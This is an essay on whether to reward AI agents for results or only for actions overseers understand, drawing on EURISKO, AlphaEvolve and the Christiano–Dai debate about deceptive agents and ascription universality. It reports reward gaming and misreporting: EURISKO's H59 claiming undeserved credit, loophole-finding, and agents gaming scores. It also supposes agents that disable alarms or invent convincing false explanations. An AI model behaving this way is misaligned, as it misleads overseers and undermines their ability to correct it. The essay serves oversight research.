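Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986), in *Explanation-Based Generalization*, give the example of a program that has to learn when one object can safely go on top of another. Its definition says that this is safe if the lower object is not fragile or the upper one is lighter. The program sees a single example, a red box on a blue end table. It knows that the box has a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1, and who owns each object. It also has a *domain theory*, a set of general rules and facts, according to which weight is volume times density and an end table normally weighs 5. The program then proceeds as follows:

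1. It multiplies 1 by 0.1 and finds that the box weighs 0.1.
2. It assumes that the table weighs 5, like other end tables.
3. It concludes that the box is lighter than the table, and therefore safe to stack on it.
4. It looks back at what this proof used. The volume and density of the box mattered, and so did the fact that the lower object was an end table. The colours and the owners did not.
5. It works out the general conditions under which the same proof would succeed. Any object whose volume times density is less than 5 can safely go on any end table.

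A program that looked for features shared by many safe stacks would have needed far more examples. It would also have had to consider many simpler features, such as whether the owners were of different sexes, before reaching the product of volume and density.

Any errors in the theory can carry over to the new rule. A box weighing 4 might break a glass end table, but the theory classifies it as safe because it is lighter than the table. The program may also derive two different weights for an end table if it is given that table's volume and density. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that most real problems lack an adequate theory. Economics cannot prove that a certain share will double in price. The rules of chess determine whether any opening move is good, but nobody could complete the calculation.

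Every rule follows from the theory, so the program could already have worked out anything it learns, but learning the rule saves time. LEX, a program that solved calculus problems, searched for a sequence of steps that would remove the integral sign. It could prove from its solution of ∫7x² dx that moving the constant outside the integral is a useful first step for any constant times a power of *x*, except *x*⁻¹. It could then take that step on later problems of this kind without a search.

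### When correct rules slow a program down

Saving time turned out to be harder than proving rules correct. Minton (1988), in *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning*, pointed out that a program must keep testing whether each of its rules applies, and that these tests can take longer than the search they save. Researchers call this the utility problem. Minton worked on PRODIGY, a program that made plans for tasks such as stacking blocks and scheduling jobs in a workshop. It learned rules about which choices to make or avoid, and estimated the value of each one:

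value per decision = (time saved when the rule applies × how often it applies) − time spent testing it

Here are some invented figures for three rules, all of them correct:

| Rule | Time to test | How often it applies | Time saved when it applies | Value per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 ms | 1 in 50 | 60 ms | −0.8 ms |
| A, in a simpler form | 0.5 ms | 1 in 50 | 60 ms | +0.7 ms |
| B | 2 ms | 1 in 10 | 60 ms | +4 ms |

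PRODIGY rewrote its rules in simpler forms, as in the second row, and then monitored their performance. It typically kept only about 20% of them, according to Zito-Wolf's review of Minton's book on the program (*Book Review*, 1991). With those rules it solved problems two to three times as fast, close to what it achieved with rules written by people. Both the rewriting and the monitoring were essential to this result.

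A proof could therefore warrant the claim that a rule was correct, but the decision to keep the rule had to rest on a record of its results. That record could also be misleading, because, as Zito-Wolf notes, when several rules save the same piece of search, useless ones can take some of the credit from a good one, and PRODIGY may then discard the good one. The designers of *COMPOSER*, a later program, criticised PRODIGY for estimating some quantities from a single example. They defined a rule's value as the change it makes to the performance of a particular planner with its existing rules, and adopted a rule only when it was very likely to be an improvement.

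Other researchers used theory to work out when the method would succeed. Etzioni (1990), in *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works*, traced PRODIGY's success to problems with nonrecursive explanations, meaning explanations that do not contain smaller copies of themselves. His theory predicted how PRODIGY would perform on a wide range of problems. *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* describes a later method that guarantees that using a rule takes no more computation than the problem solving it replaces. This prevents the worst cases, but how often a rule will help still depends on which problems come up.

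### How EURISKO scored its heuristics

Lenat's program EURISKO gave every concept, including every heuristic, a score between 0 and 1,000 called Worth (*EURISKO*, 1983). It used these scores in place of a theory that could prove a heuristic was good. Lenat's best-known test of the program was a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships. The energy gun, a weapon in the game, started with a Worth of 500. Simulated battles showed that a ship could carry enough armour to be immune to it. Ships with energy guns kept losing, and the gun's score fell to 100.

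The program also used battles to produce new heuristics. It compared the winning fleet with the losing one and wrote several general rules that would each have favoured the winner. It discarded any that did not fit earlier battles. If more than one remained, it designed fleets that followed one rule and broke the others, and made them fight. This small experiment can distinguish a feature that wins battles from one that the winning fleet happened to have.

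EURISKO still sometimes misinterpreted its results. When the energy gun failed, it inferred that a weapon unable to hit anything at one range is probably not worth having in large numbers. Lenat thought this was good advice, but the gun had failed mainly because of the armour.

Lenat entered EURISKO's fleet in a national tournament in 1981 and won, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. Most opponents brought about 20 large ships, while EURISKO's fleet had 96, mostly small, slow and heavily armoured. In a typical first exchange of fire, it lost about 15 ships and destroyed 5, which left it with about 81 ships against the enemy's 15.

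Many of EURISKO's ideas were loopholes. Under the rules, a hit on the crew reduced its size to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit on the crew made no difference. Lenat admits that discoveries like this have little to do with real warships, but he wanted to win the tournament, and the score measured that. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, which made many of the best designs illegal or useless. More general heuristics, such as one that recommended nearly extreme choices, survived the change, and EURISKO won again. The second win tested those heuristics under new rules, though only in one game and with Lenat's help.

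### A heuristic that took credit

Scoring a heuristic by its results requires a correct record of which results it produced. EURISKO kept that record itself. *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, published by the Alicia Patterson Foundation, describes how each concept had an entry for its creator. At first every entry contained Lenat's name, but over time more and more contained the name of the heuristic that had produced the concept.

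One of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, H59, soon reached a Worth of 999. Lenat was excited, but could not see what made it so good. After monitoring it closely, he found that whenever the program made a highly valued conjecture, H59 added its name to the list of discoverers, though it had contributed nothing. The heuristics could alter any part of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he might add, so he eventually put a small part of the program where they could not change it.

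Looking at how H59 got its score was enough to expose it, as with GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating on METR's tasks. Switching H59 off could also have exposed it, since EURISKO would have made the same discoveries without it, but someone would first have had to suspect that the score was undeserved.

EURISKO also relied on more than results. After each overnight run, Lenat removed heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded "those he understood and liked". He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the tournament victory and the program 40%, and said that neither could have won alone. EURISKO therefore cannot show how far a system would get if it rewarded heuristics only for their results.

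Lenat also needed an explanation to get EURISKO working. His earlier program, AM, had found interesting mathematical concepts by making small changes to code in the programming language LISP. When he applied the same method to heuristics, nearly everything it produced was useless. He came to believe that AM had succeeded because LISP can express many mathematical ideas in a line or two, so a small change often gives another meaningful idea. Some of his heuristics had single parts more than a page long. He divided the heuristics into smaller parts, reducing the average length from 60 lines to 3, and the old method began to produce good heuristics. AM's success in mathematics had not shown that the method depended on the length of the code. Lenat conceded that he had based his explanation on the same cases it was meant to account for, and that only new tasks could test it.

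### A wheel that got faster

People may improve their tools in a similar way. In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues tested this with a wheel that rolled down a short sloping track. The wheel had four spokes with a weight on each, and people could make it faster by moving the weights. It turns more easily when the weights are close to the centre, and it gets a better start when they are slightly unbalanced in the right direction.

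Derex and colleagues put people in chains of five. Each person had five attempts, and the next person saw the last two wheel arrangements and their speeds. Each person kept what worked and changed it a little, and the average speed rose from about 124 metres an hour among the first people in the chains to about 146 among the last. The best possible speed was about 154. Everyone was also tested on which of two wheels would be faster, and the last people in the chains did no better than the first.

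In other chains, people also wrote down a theory of what made the wheel fast and passed it on, but these chains improved no faster. Most of the theories covered only one of the two factors, and people who inherited one tended to try arrangements that fitted it. They understood that factor better than people without a theory did, but the other factor worse. The experiment shows that a partial explanation can narrow a search, although a correct theory of both factors would presumably have led people straight to the fastest wheel.

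François Osiurak and colleagues disputed the main conclusion in 2021. They repeated part of the experiment and found that people's understanding did increase as the wheels got faster. They argue that our ability to reason about physical objects is an important part of how technology improves. Their result casts doubt on the claim that understanding stays the same, but it does not establish that understanding caused the improvement, because people who see faster wheels have better examples to learn from. All participants in the original experiment already knew something about wheels and weights, so it does not show whether people with no understanding would have made the same progress.

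The task also suited trial and error unusually well, since anyone could measure a wheel's speed in under a minute and a bad wheel did no harm. Someone making small changes to a medicine or a bridge may have to wait years to find out whether a change was a mistake.

### Batch normalisation and the charge of alchemy

Researchers in machine learning often adopt a technique because it improves results and explain it later, if at all. In 2015 Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalisation, which adjusts the signals inside a network during training. For each neuron, it takes the values from a small batch of examples, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation, so 2, 4, 6 and 8 become roughly −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. The network then learns how much to scale and shift the results. With batch normalisation, an image-recognition network reached the same accuracy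 in a fourteenth of the training steps.

Ioffe and Szegedy also proposed that batch normalisation helps by reducing what they called "internal covariate shift". They meant that as a network learns, each layer changes the signals it sends to the next, so later layers must keep adapting to new inputs. Thousands of researchers adopted the technique, and many repeated the explanation.

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi accepted an award at the largest machine learning conference for earlier work with Ben Recht. In his speech he used batch normalization as an example of what was wrong with the field, complaining that nobody had produced good evidence for the explanation of why it works. He compared machine learning to alchemy, which had produced useful metals and glass but also false theories of medicine. He thought working this way was acceptable for photo-sharing systems, but not for systems that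 affect health care or public debate. He also described a case in which someone changed how a software library rounded numbers, and another team's model went from an error rate below 25% to one above 99%. The engineers did not know why their model depended on the rounding.

Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He pointed out that people built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and steam engines before they had thermodynamics. He also warned that researchers had once neglected neural networks for more than ten years, despite good evidence that they worked, because theory could not explain them.

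LeCun's examples show that a demand for theory can delay a good invention. But all of them succeeded, and people have also adopted practices without a theory that failed, such as bloodletting. Rahimi wanted simple experiments that would show what each part of a system contributes. He was not asking people to stop using a technique until they had a complete theory.

In 2018, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues tested the explanation that batch normalisation works by reducing shifts in each layer's inputs. They trained a network with batch normalisation but added random noise to the normalised signals. The noise changed at every step, so each layer's inputs shifted more than in a network without batch normalisation. If the explanation were right, this should have removed most of the benefit. The noisy network still trained almost as well as one with normal batch normalisation, and better than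 one with none. They proposed that the technique instead makes the effect of each small adjustment to the network more predictable, which allows training to take larger steps.

Researchers kept using batch normalisation when its explanation failed, and they had no reason to stop, because its results had never depended on the explanation. A better explanation was still useful. In 2021 Andrew Brock and colleagues at DeepMind listed several separate benefits of batch normalisation and found another way to obtain each. They then built networks without it that matched or beat the best existing ones at recognising images and avoided some of its disadvantages, such as its dependence on batch size.

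In 2020, Noam Shazeer published several successful designs for part of a language model without explaining why they worked. He wrote, "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence." The designs change the layers that process each word separately, so that one set of signals controls how much of another set passes through. Models with these layers predicted missing text slightly better than models of the same size without them.

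Shazeer's joke was at least candid, and later evidence supports his design. In 2021 Sharan Narang and colleagues, including Shazeer, compared many proposed improvements to this kind of model under the same conditions. Shazeer's made a meaningful difference, but most did not, even though each of those had originally come with encouraging results and often an explanation. The test was not fully independent, because it used much of the same software as his original experiments. Other organisations have since used the design in their own large models.

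### Programs that write and test programs

In 2025 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, which resembles EURISKO but uses language models to propose changes to code. People give it a program to improve and an automatic way to score the result. AlphaEvolve runs each new version and uses the most successful ones as the basis for further proposals. A high score is enough to keep a program, whether or not anyone can explain it.

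A high score is stronger evidence on some tasks than on others. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. For more than fifty years, the best general method of this kind had needed 49. Anyone can confirm the result by writing out the algebra.

Google also used AlphaEvolve to improve the heuristic that assigns jobs to computers in its data centres. A simulator scored each candidate on past workloads, and Google then tested the best one on more recent workloads that the search had not used. Measurements taken after Google put the new heuristic into use agreed with the simulator. The heuristic recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources, which would otherwise have gone unused.

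This heuristic is short enough to read. If a job would take a share *c* of a computer's free processors and a share *m* of its free memory, the computer's score is

−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and the job goes to the computer with the highest score. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory:

| Computer | Free processors | Free memory | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 40 GB | 0.2 | 0.2 | −2.4 |
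| Second | 20 | 16 GB | 0.1 | 0.5 | −5.8 |

The heuristic chooses the first computer. The job would leave the second with 18 free processors but only 8 gigabytes of free memory, so later jobs might be unable to use most of those processors. The last two terms of the formula penalise this kind of imbalance. Google's engineers could have used a neural network for the task, but preferred a rule they could read and correct. The formula suggests why the heuristic works but doesn't explain why these particular terms should be better than other ways to penalise imbalance, so Google has only the test results as grounds for preferring them.

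AlphaEvolve also finds loopholes, as EURISKO did. Later in 2025 Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Wagner tried it on 67 mathematical problems. When a scoring program checked a condition only at certain points, for example, AlphaEvolve sometimes found an answer that met the condition only at those points. The mathematicians had to make their scoring programs stricter. In other cases they could learn from its output. Its programs for one geometry problem suggested a general pattern, which another AI system then proved.

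Scores are a less reliable guide when the aim is a method that will work in new settings. In 2026 researchers at Anthropic had several copies of its model Claude look for better ways to train a strong model on answers from a weaker one. Each method was judged by how much it closed the gap between the weak model's score and the score the strong model gets when trained on correct answers. If those scores are 60% and 80%, a method that reaches 75% has closed three quarters of the gap. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in a week. The Claude agents closed 97% after about 800 hours of combined work.

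That figure is for the best of many attempts, measured on the same tasks the agents used to choose it. On new tasks, the agents' best method closed 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. When the researchers tried it in training Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, they found no statistically significant improvement. Some agents also raised their scores by avoiding the problem, for instance by ignoring the weak teacher and choosing the most common answer. The researchers could still follow what the agents did, but warned that later systems might produce methods that are much harder for people to check.

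## The case for and against rewarding only what people understand

Suppose a hospital trains an AI agent to protect its computer network from attackers. The agent makes changes to the network, and an overseer sets its reward. Under *foresight approval*, the overseer rewards a change only if they can see beforehand why it is good. Under *hindsight reward*, they reward whatever turned out well. An overseer could also take a position in between and reward a success only after finding an explanation for it. The policies give different rewards for the same behaviour:

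| What the agent does | Foresight approval | Success plus explanation | Hindsight reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes a known flaw, and attacks fall | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fixes a known flaw, but attacks rise for another reason | Yes | No | No |
| Changes an obscure setting, attacks fall, and engineers later find out why | No | Yes | Yes |
| Changes an obscure setting, attacks fall, and nobody finds out why | No | No | Yes |
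| Disables an alarm, so that attacks only seem to fall | Only if the change looks good in advance | Only if a false explanation convinces the overseer | Yes |

MONA, the training method that David Lindner described on AXRP, uses foresight approval for long-term plans. Sometimes there is no alternative, because an agent might support basic science that leads to a cancer treatment 40 years later, and nobody can wait that long to set its reward. Paul Christiano points out that the overseer can still carry out an action, watch its short-term effects and use them to predict only the later ones.

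The position in between is less cautious than it looks, because people find explanations too easily once they know the result. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who were told that a particular outcome had occurred rated it as having been more likely than did those who weren't told the result. An overseer who knows that the number of attacks fell may likewise accept the first explanation that fits. Testing the explanation can guard against this. If engineers think the obscure setting blocks a certain kind of attack, they can try that attack on a spare computer with and without the setting.

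### The exchange between Dai and Christiano

In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano imagines an AI system that recommends a particle accelerator design and defends it with physics that nobody can follow. People can build the accelerator and see what happens, or refuse because they don't understand the physics. If they always refuse in such cases, they permanently give up a large range of things the system could do for them.

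Wei Dai questioned this in an online discussion with Christiano in early 2019. If the overseer can't understand the reason for an action, he asked, why not just give it a low rating? Christiano's answer, which he developed over several replies, amounts to the following argument:

1. Training on a great many cases can teach an agent things its overseer does not know.
2. As a result, some actions work for reasons that the overseer would find very hard to discover.
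3. If the overseer rewards only what they understand, the agent will not learn to take those actions, and it will be less capable than agents trained on results.
4. If the overseer instead accepts "it worked" as a reason, they will reward whatever looks good to them.
5. The agent may know how to make a bad result look good.
6. So accepting "it worked" can train the agent to mislead the overseer.
7. So the overseer must either accept a less capable agent or risk a deceptive one, unless they know everything relevant that the agent knows.

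Dai and Christiano misunderstood each other for part of the discussion. Dai had assumed the agent would be trained with foresight approval, since Christiano had recommended something like it in earlier work, and could not see how such an agent would learn to deceive anyone. Christiano explained that he was sometimes describing why foresight approval would make agents less capable, and sometimes why the obvious remedy would make them unsafe. Someone could accept either claim without the other, since premises 1 to 3 support the first and premises 4 to 6 support the second.

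### How much an overseer gives up

Premise 3 depends on what it means to understand an action. Dai said he meant only that the overseer can see that the action is good, not that they can state a reason. On this reading, foresight approval allows much more. For example, a health ministry could approve azithromycin based on its trial results. Similarly, if an agent proposes an unexplained setting for the hospital's computers, the overseer can try it on a random half of them and approve it for the rest if attacks on that half decrease.

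Christiano replied that if the overseer accepts this kind of evidence, the agent may again know something the overseer doesn't, such as why the action was bad even though it looked good. That is true if the agent can affect the evidence. But if an outside company counts the attacks with equipment the agent can neither reach nor predict, the overseer has much less reason to fear that the count is false. Christiano's objection is therefore weakest where the overseer controls the test.

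However, trials cannot recover everything that foresight approval gives up. They suit a rule that people will apply many times, like a setting or a drug. An agent's skill may instead consist of thousands of different decisions, each made once, as a strong chess program's does. Testing whether the agent does well overall can give the overseer a reason to trust its judgement, but it doesn't let them see that a particular decision is good.

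Dai also suggested that losing some ability would not matter for long, because people could make the overseer more capable later. Christiano thought the loss would remain, because by the time the overseer understood the original action, the agent could find more sophisticated ones that worked for reasons the stronger overseer still could not discover. This is plausible if agents and overseers improve at about the same rate, but we can't infer from it how large the loss would be. If people can understand or test nearly all the useful actions, a hospital might give up very little.

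The rule is also hard to apply. Christiano noted that people do not understand all the consequences of *any* action, so "reward only what you understand" cannot require them to foresee everything. Someone who fixes a known flaw understands why the repair should keep attackers out, but may not know that it will slow down a machine in the X-ray department. A workable rule must specify which consequences matter and how confident the overseer must be about them.

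### Why an agent might mislead its overseer

Premise 5 does not assume that the agent is malicious. The hospital wants protection from attacks, but it gives the agent a high reward when no attack *appears* to have happened. Training therefore pushes the agent towards actions that convince the overseer that there was no attack. Disabling the alarms might do this more reliably than stopping the attackers. Christiano adds that an agent trained to acquire money for someone could learn to convince them that they were rich.

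Another participant in the discussion imagined an agent with a harmful aim. It would search for plans that served this aim and looked good to the overseer, then attach an innocent explanation to the one it chose. Dai replied that further training should remove such an agent, because training would move towards a similar agent that earned more reward by caring a little less about the harmful aim and a little more about approval.

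This is a reasonable argument against the harmful aim surviving, at least where the aim reduces the agent's reward. If it doesn't reduce reward during training, nothing in this argument would remove it. Dai also thought the agent that remained could still be dangerous. If it tried too hard to look good to the overseer, it would find errors in how the overseer judged it, such as bugs in a program or situations so unusual that the overseer's judgement failed.

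### When the overseer also relies on past results

If accepting "it worked" as a reason is risky, an overseer who uses foresight approval should avoid it too. But Christiano admitted that overseers sometimes expect an action to go well only because similar actions have gone well before. He thought they would lose a great deal by giving up this reasoning, and that it brings back the risk even when they judge an action before seeing its result.

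Dai gave an example with no AI agent. Suppose he has an imperfect detector of network attacks and tries various ways to protect his network. One of them happens to make the detector report "no attack" during an attack, so he concludes that the method works and uses it more. Dai wondered how this fitted with Christiano's earlier remark that people who make sophisticated decisions themselves understand why those decisions work.

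Christiano had already allowed two exceptions to that remark. People may find a good action by luck, or they may run a very powerful search, which he thought dangerous for the same reason as a trained agent. Dai and an agent may therefore differ mostly in how many options they consider. Suppose there are 10,000 possible changes to a network, and 10 of them fool the detector into rating them above any real protection. If Dai tries 20 changes at random, there is about a 2% chance that they include any of the 10. An agent that can predict the detector's response to all 10,000 and chooses the highest-rated change will always choose one of the 10.

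Past results are therefore safer to rely on for someone who tries a few things than for someone who rewards the winner of a huge search, even if both use the same detector. This also means foresight approval cannot completely ban outcome evidence. An overseer who approves an action because "things like this have worked" needs to ask who collected those results and how hard anyone searched for actions that would produce them.

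### Attached explanations

Dai suggested that the agent could explain each action, giving the overseer a hint for judging it. Christiano saw two difficulties. First, the overseer sometimes needs a hint about why an action is *bad*, and an agent seeking approval has no reason to give one. He thought a second agent that argued against the action might, as in a method called debate, but it was uncertain whether debate would work. Second, the agent may have learned complicated regularities from its training that no hint can convey.

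An overseer could add a reward for how informative an agent's explanations are. William Saunders writes in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that when an honest explanation would make the overseer think worse of an action, the agent may still withhold the explanation, or choose actions that are easy to explain over better ones.

Saunders proposes that the overseer remember earlier explanations and rate each action *before* reading the new one. The agent then earns a further reward for telling the overseer anything they could not have worked out from what they already knew. Suppose an action appears to be worth 8 points, is really worth 2, and comes with an explanation worth 3:

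| | Agent hides the problem | Agent explains the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after reading the explanation | 8 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Saunders's proposal, first time | 8 | 8 + 3 = 11 |
| Saunders's proposal, once the overseer knows | 2 | 2 + 0 = 2 |

In the top row, the agent does better by hiding the problem. Saunders's proposal makes revealing the problem the better option, and the action is then no longer worth proposing. Software companies use a similar incentive when they pay outsiders to report security flaws. Because training treats each action separately, the agent has no reason to hide a trick now so it can reuse it later.

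Saunders acknowledges that the proposal has limits. Because each kind of explanation earns a reward only once, the agent gets little practice at explaining. It may also learn to carry out a deceptive action before it learns to explain one, leaving the overseer unprotected in the meantime. An explanation must also help the overseer recognise a whole class of similar actions, or the agent can change the action slightly and earn the reward again. The proposal does not help with any deceptive actions that lack such a general explanation.

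### More data or a stronger overseer

Dai thought the overseer might be at a disadvantage because the agent had learned from all its past training, while the overseer started afresh with each action. Letting the overseer consult the training data might help. Christiano agreed that this made the problem less hopeless, but he did not agree that it solved it. Training makes many small adjustments to the agent, and people who look through the same data may not find the patterns those adjustments captured, just as two doctors can learn different things from the same 100,000 case notes.

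People could also use a much more capable overseer. Christiano's plan, called iterated amplification, combines people with many copies of an existing AI system, uses the combination to train a better system, and repeats the process. But a more capable overseer may still not know everything the agent knows. In Rohin Shah's example from the Alignment Newsletter, which summarises AI safety research, an agent is supposed to write original fiction but copies from an obscure book. The overseer is cleverer than the agent, but hasn't read that book and cannot search every book ever published, so it rewards the copy as original.

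The overseer need not judge every action, which makes the computing required less of an obstacle. If judging an action takes ten times as much computing as producing it, judging every action multiplies the computing needed for training by about 11. Judging one in a hundred adds only 10%. The agent then has to learn from fewer rewards, which works only if it can apply what it learns from them to the other actions.

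### An overseer who knows what the agent knows

Christiano called the property he wanted *ascription universality*. Roughly, an overseer has it if, after learning what the agent believes, we would still have no reason to prefer any of the agent's beliefs to the overseer's. He defined this using expectations, which are best estimates of uncertain quantities. Let E be our expectations, E₁ the overseer's and E₂ the agent's. The overseer's beliefs *dominate* the agent's, from our point of view, if

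E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

for every quantity X that stays within some limits, and for every suitably simple piece of information Φ about the two sets of beliefs. The left side is our estimate of X once we have that information. The right side is what we then think the overseer's estimate is. The equation requires them to be the same.

Suppose we want to estimate the number of break-ins to the hospital's network next month, and we learn that the overseer expects 2 and the agent expects 10. If the overseer dominates the agent, our own estimate should be 2. If we would raise it to 5 because the agent might have noticed something the overseer missed, the overseer does not dominate the agent. Our trust in the overseer is reasonable only if the overseer has already taken account of whatever led the agent to expect 10.

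"Ascription" is how we decide what the agent believes. We cannot rely on asking it, since it might hide something or be unable to answer. Christiano therefore includes any beliefs that we could reasonably ascribe to it from how it works and what it does. If a chess program always avoids a certain line of play, for instance, we might infer that it believes that line loses. An interpretation is unreasonable if the knowledge comes from the interpretation rather than from the agent. The Alignment Newsletter gives the example of a program that answers "yes" to every question, including whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true. We should not credit the program with knowing that the theorem is true.

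An overseer is ascription universal if its stated beliefs dominate those of every computation it might have to judge. It may use more computing power to judge larger computations, though Christiano hoped it would need only slightly more than they use.

The Alignment Newsletter shows how such an overseer would avoid the dilemma. Let U(a) be how good an action *a* is, and suppose the overseer gives a reward of E₁[U(a)], their best estimate of U(a). The agent chooses an action with a higher reward than the alternatives, so the overseer expects that action to be better. Since we trust the overseer's beliefs over the agent's and our own, we should expect the same. If the agent knew that its story was copied or that the alarm was off, the overseer would know this too and would lower the reward.

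The argument depends on the agent continuing to choose the actions that would earn the most reward, which it might not do after training. In another example from the Newsletter, an agent behaves well until it sees that someone has found the factors of a certain enormous number, and then turns on its users. The agent cannot be said to know during training that it will do this, so an overseer who knows everything the agent knows may miss it. Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, raised the related possibility that training might search for ways to betray the overseer and leave only the results in the finished model, as a list of responses with no beliefs behind them. The overseer would then have to understand the whole training process.

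The definition also depends on *our* trust. An overseer that chose the most persuasive of all possible arguments might convince us of falsehoods, and Shah notes that the definition does not rule this out. Christiano accepted that he was defining what would make people expect good results, not what would guarantee them. When he proposed it, he did not think any of his practical designs was likely to satisfy the definition without further ideas.

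### Why the overseer cannot ignore an opaque method

Christiano argues that we can have reason to trust what a method implies even if nobody knows why it works, so a trustworthy overseer cannot ignore such methods. His example is a program that searches many simple programs for one that correctly labels a set of photographs, then applies it to a new photograph. The selected program's success on the first set gives us reason to trust what it implies about the new photograph, for instance that it contains a curve typical of dogs. An overseer who ignored this would have less information than the program uses.

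Sometimes the overseer could fairly easily recover the assumptions behind a method's predictions. Suppose the winning program predicts who will win at poker by assuming that Bob's eyes twitch when he lies. The overseer can calculate how probable the past results would be if this were true and if it were false. If they would be much more probable if it were true, the overseer should come to believe it, and can then follow the same steps to the program's conclusions.

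Other methods may be much stranger. Christiano describes one that forecasts the stock market by filling in a large table of numbers to satisfy certain mathematical conditions. To use the information in the table, an overseer would have to find out which fact about the world each row stands for. Christiano thinks the overseer may be able to do this by looking for an interpretation that explains both the conditions and the good forecasts. But he does not expect every good method of reasoning to have a clear argument in its favour, and he says the overseer would have to infer from its success that a method without one works.

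So even Christiano's ideal overseer would sometimes rely on evidence from a method's outcomes. It must understand everything the method implies, but that may be easier than understanding why the method works.

### The test of Ramanujan

Ramanujan is a hard case for this proposal. If an AI system found theorems as he did, and people reasoning in explicit steps couldn't match its beliefs, those people could not be ascription universal.

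Some of Ramanujan's insights were less mysterious than the stories suggest. A friend once read him a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to *n*, where *n* is between 50 and 500. The numbers of the houses on one side of house *x* add up to the same total as those on the other side. Ramanujan immediately gave a continued fraction, a kind of nested fraction, that solved the puzzle for streets of any length. If we write out the two totals and simplify, we get

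x² = n(n + 1)/2, and therefore (2n + 1)² − 8x² = 1

This is an example of Pell's equation, which mathematicians had long solved with continued fractions. The answer is house 204 on a street of 288. Someone who had spent years on such problems could recognise the equation within seconds. Ramanujan also told a hospital visitor that 1729 is the smallest number that is the sum of two positive cubes in two different ways. According to Bruce Berndt, who edited Ramanujan's notebooks, he had written this down years earlier.

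These examples weaken the objection, but they are not typical of the thousands of results he left. Dai guessed that the overseer would have to discover how the theorem-finding system worked and reproduce its reasoning. He doubted that this would be easy, since it might require a new theory of how to guess well about mathematics and far more resources than running the system. An overseer who understood every change that training made to a model would in effect be programming it by hand, and Dai did not expect hand-written programs to compete with machine learning.

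Christiano thought this was too strict. In his view, the overseer may rely on an intuition "because it works", and needs more than its track record only when the intuition implies things that nobody can check.

This reply largely answers the objection about Ramanujan. If a system's theorems have nearly always turned out to be true, and it produces only more theorems of the same sort, an overseer can believe the next one without reproducing the insight behind it. But the overseer couldn't tell from any number of correct theorems whether the system was supplying them to win trust for some aim of its own.

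### A filter and a pressure

Rewarding people for a method only if they can explain it has two effects, which call for different remedies. It filters out methods that nobody can explain, including good ones. It also pressures people who want the reward to produce plausible reasons. Kulveit's concern about people inventing reasons for good judgements relates to the second effect.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 changes to a network, and all of them appear to work. In fact 800 are good and 200 do hidden harm. At first the overseer finds a convincing explanation for 500 of the good changes and 20 of the harmful ones. After more training, the agent has learned to invent convincing reasons for a further 200 good changes and 120 harmful ones. Each good change is worth 1 point, and each harmful one costs 10:

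| Policy | Good changes rewarded | Harmful changes rewarded | Share that are good | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward every apparent success | 800 | 200 | 80% | −1,200 |
| Require an explanation, at first | 500 | 20 | 96% | 300 |
| Require an explanation, after the agent learns to invent them | 700 | 140 | 83% | −700 |

At first the filter is worth having, even though it rejects 300 good changes. This holds only if each harmful change does more than about 1.7 points of damage. If each did only 1 point, rewarding every apparent success would be worth 600 points and requiring an explanation only 480.

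The pressure then removes most of the filter's benefit. An explanation used to be good evidence that a change was safe, but now it is hardly better than no evidence, because 70% of the harmful changes have one. The overseer might not notice, since they are approving more changes than before and think they understand more of what the agent does.

Allowing more kinds of evidence, such as trial results, makes the filter less wasteful, but it reduces the pressure to invent reasons only if the agent can earn approval for an honest "I don't know why this works, but here is how to test it". The overseer can reduce that pressure directly by checking explanations against facts the agent doesn't control. With either remedy, the overseer can still use foresight approval for some kinds of action and hindsight reward for others. For example, a hospital could accept tested but unexplained settings for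 its email filter and insist on understanding anything that affects its alarms.

### People who have to answer for their decisions

Psychologists have studied the same two kinds of incentive in people. *Process accountability* means having to justify how one reached a decision, and *outcome accountability* means answering for how well it turned out. In 1999 Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed this research and concluded that accountability improves thinking only under particular conditions. It works best when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they do not know. The audience should also care about accuracy, be more interested in how people decide than in a particular result, and have a legitimate reason to ask.

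Other conditions can make people's stated reasons less informative. In 1989 Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger asked people for their views on political questions. Those who expected to explain themselves to someone whose views they knew tended to shift towards those views. Those who didn't know the listener's views considered more sides of the issue, unless they had already committed to a position. Then they mostly looked for ways to defend it. An agent that earns reward from the same overseer millions of times is likely to learn a lot about what that overseer wants to hear, so it is more like the people who knew their listener's views.

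Several early experiments favoured judging people on how they made decisions (process accountability) over judging them on results (outcome accountability). In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw found that people who expected process accountability were less inclined to keep putting money into a failing product than those who expected outcome accountability. In 1996 Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates found that process accountability could make people's confidence match their accuracy more closely, whereas outcome accountability did not help and sometimes did harm. People who are told that the result matters may just become anxious if they have no chance to learn from it.

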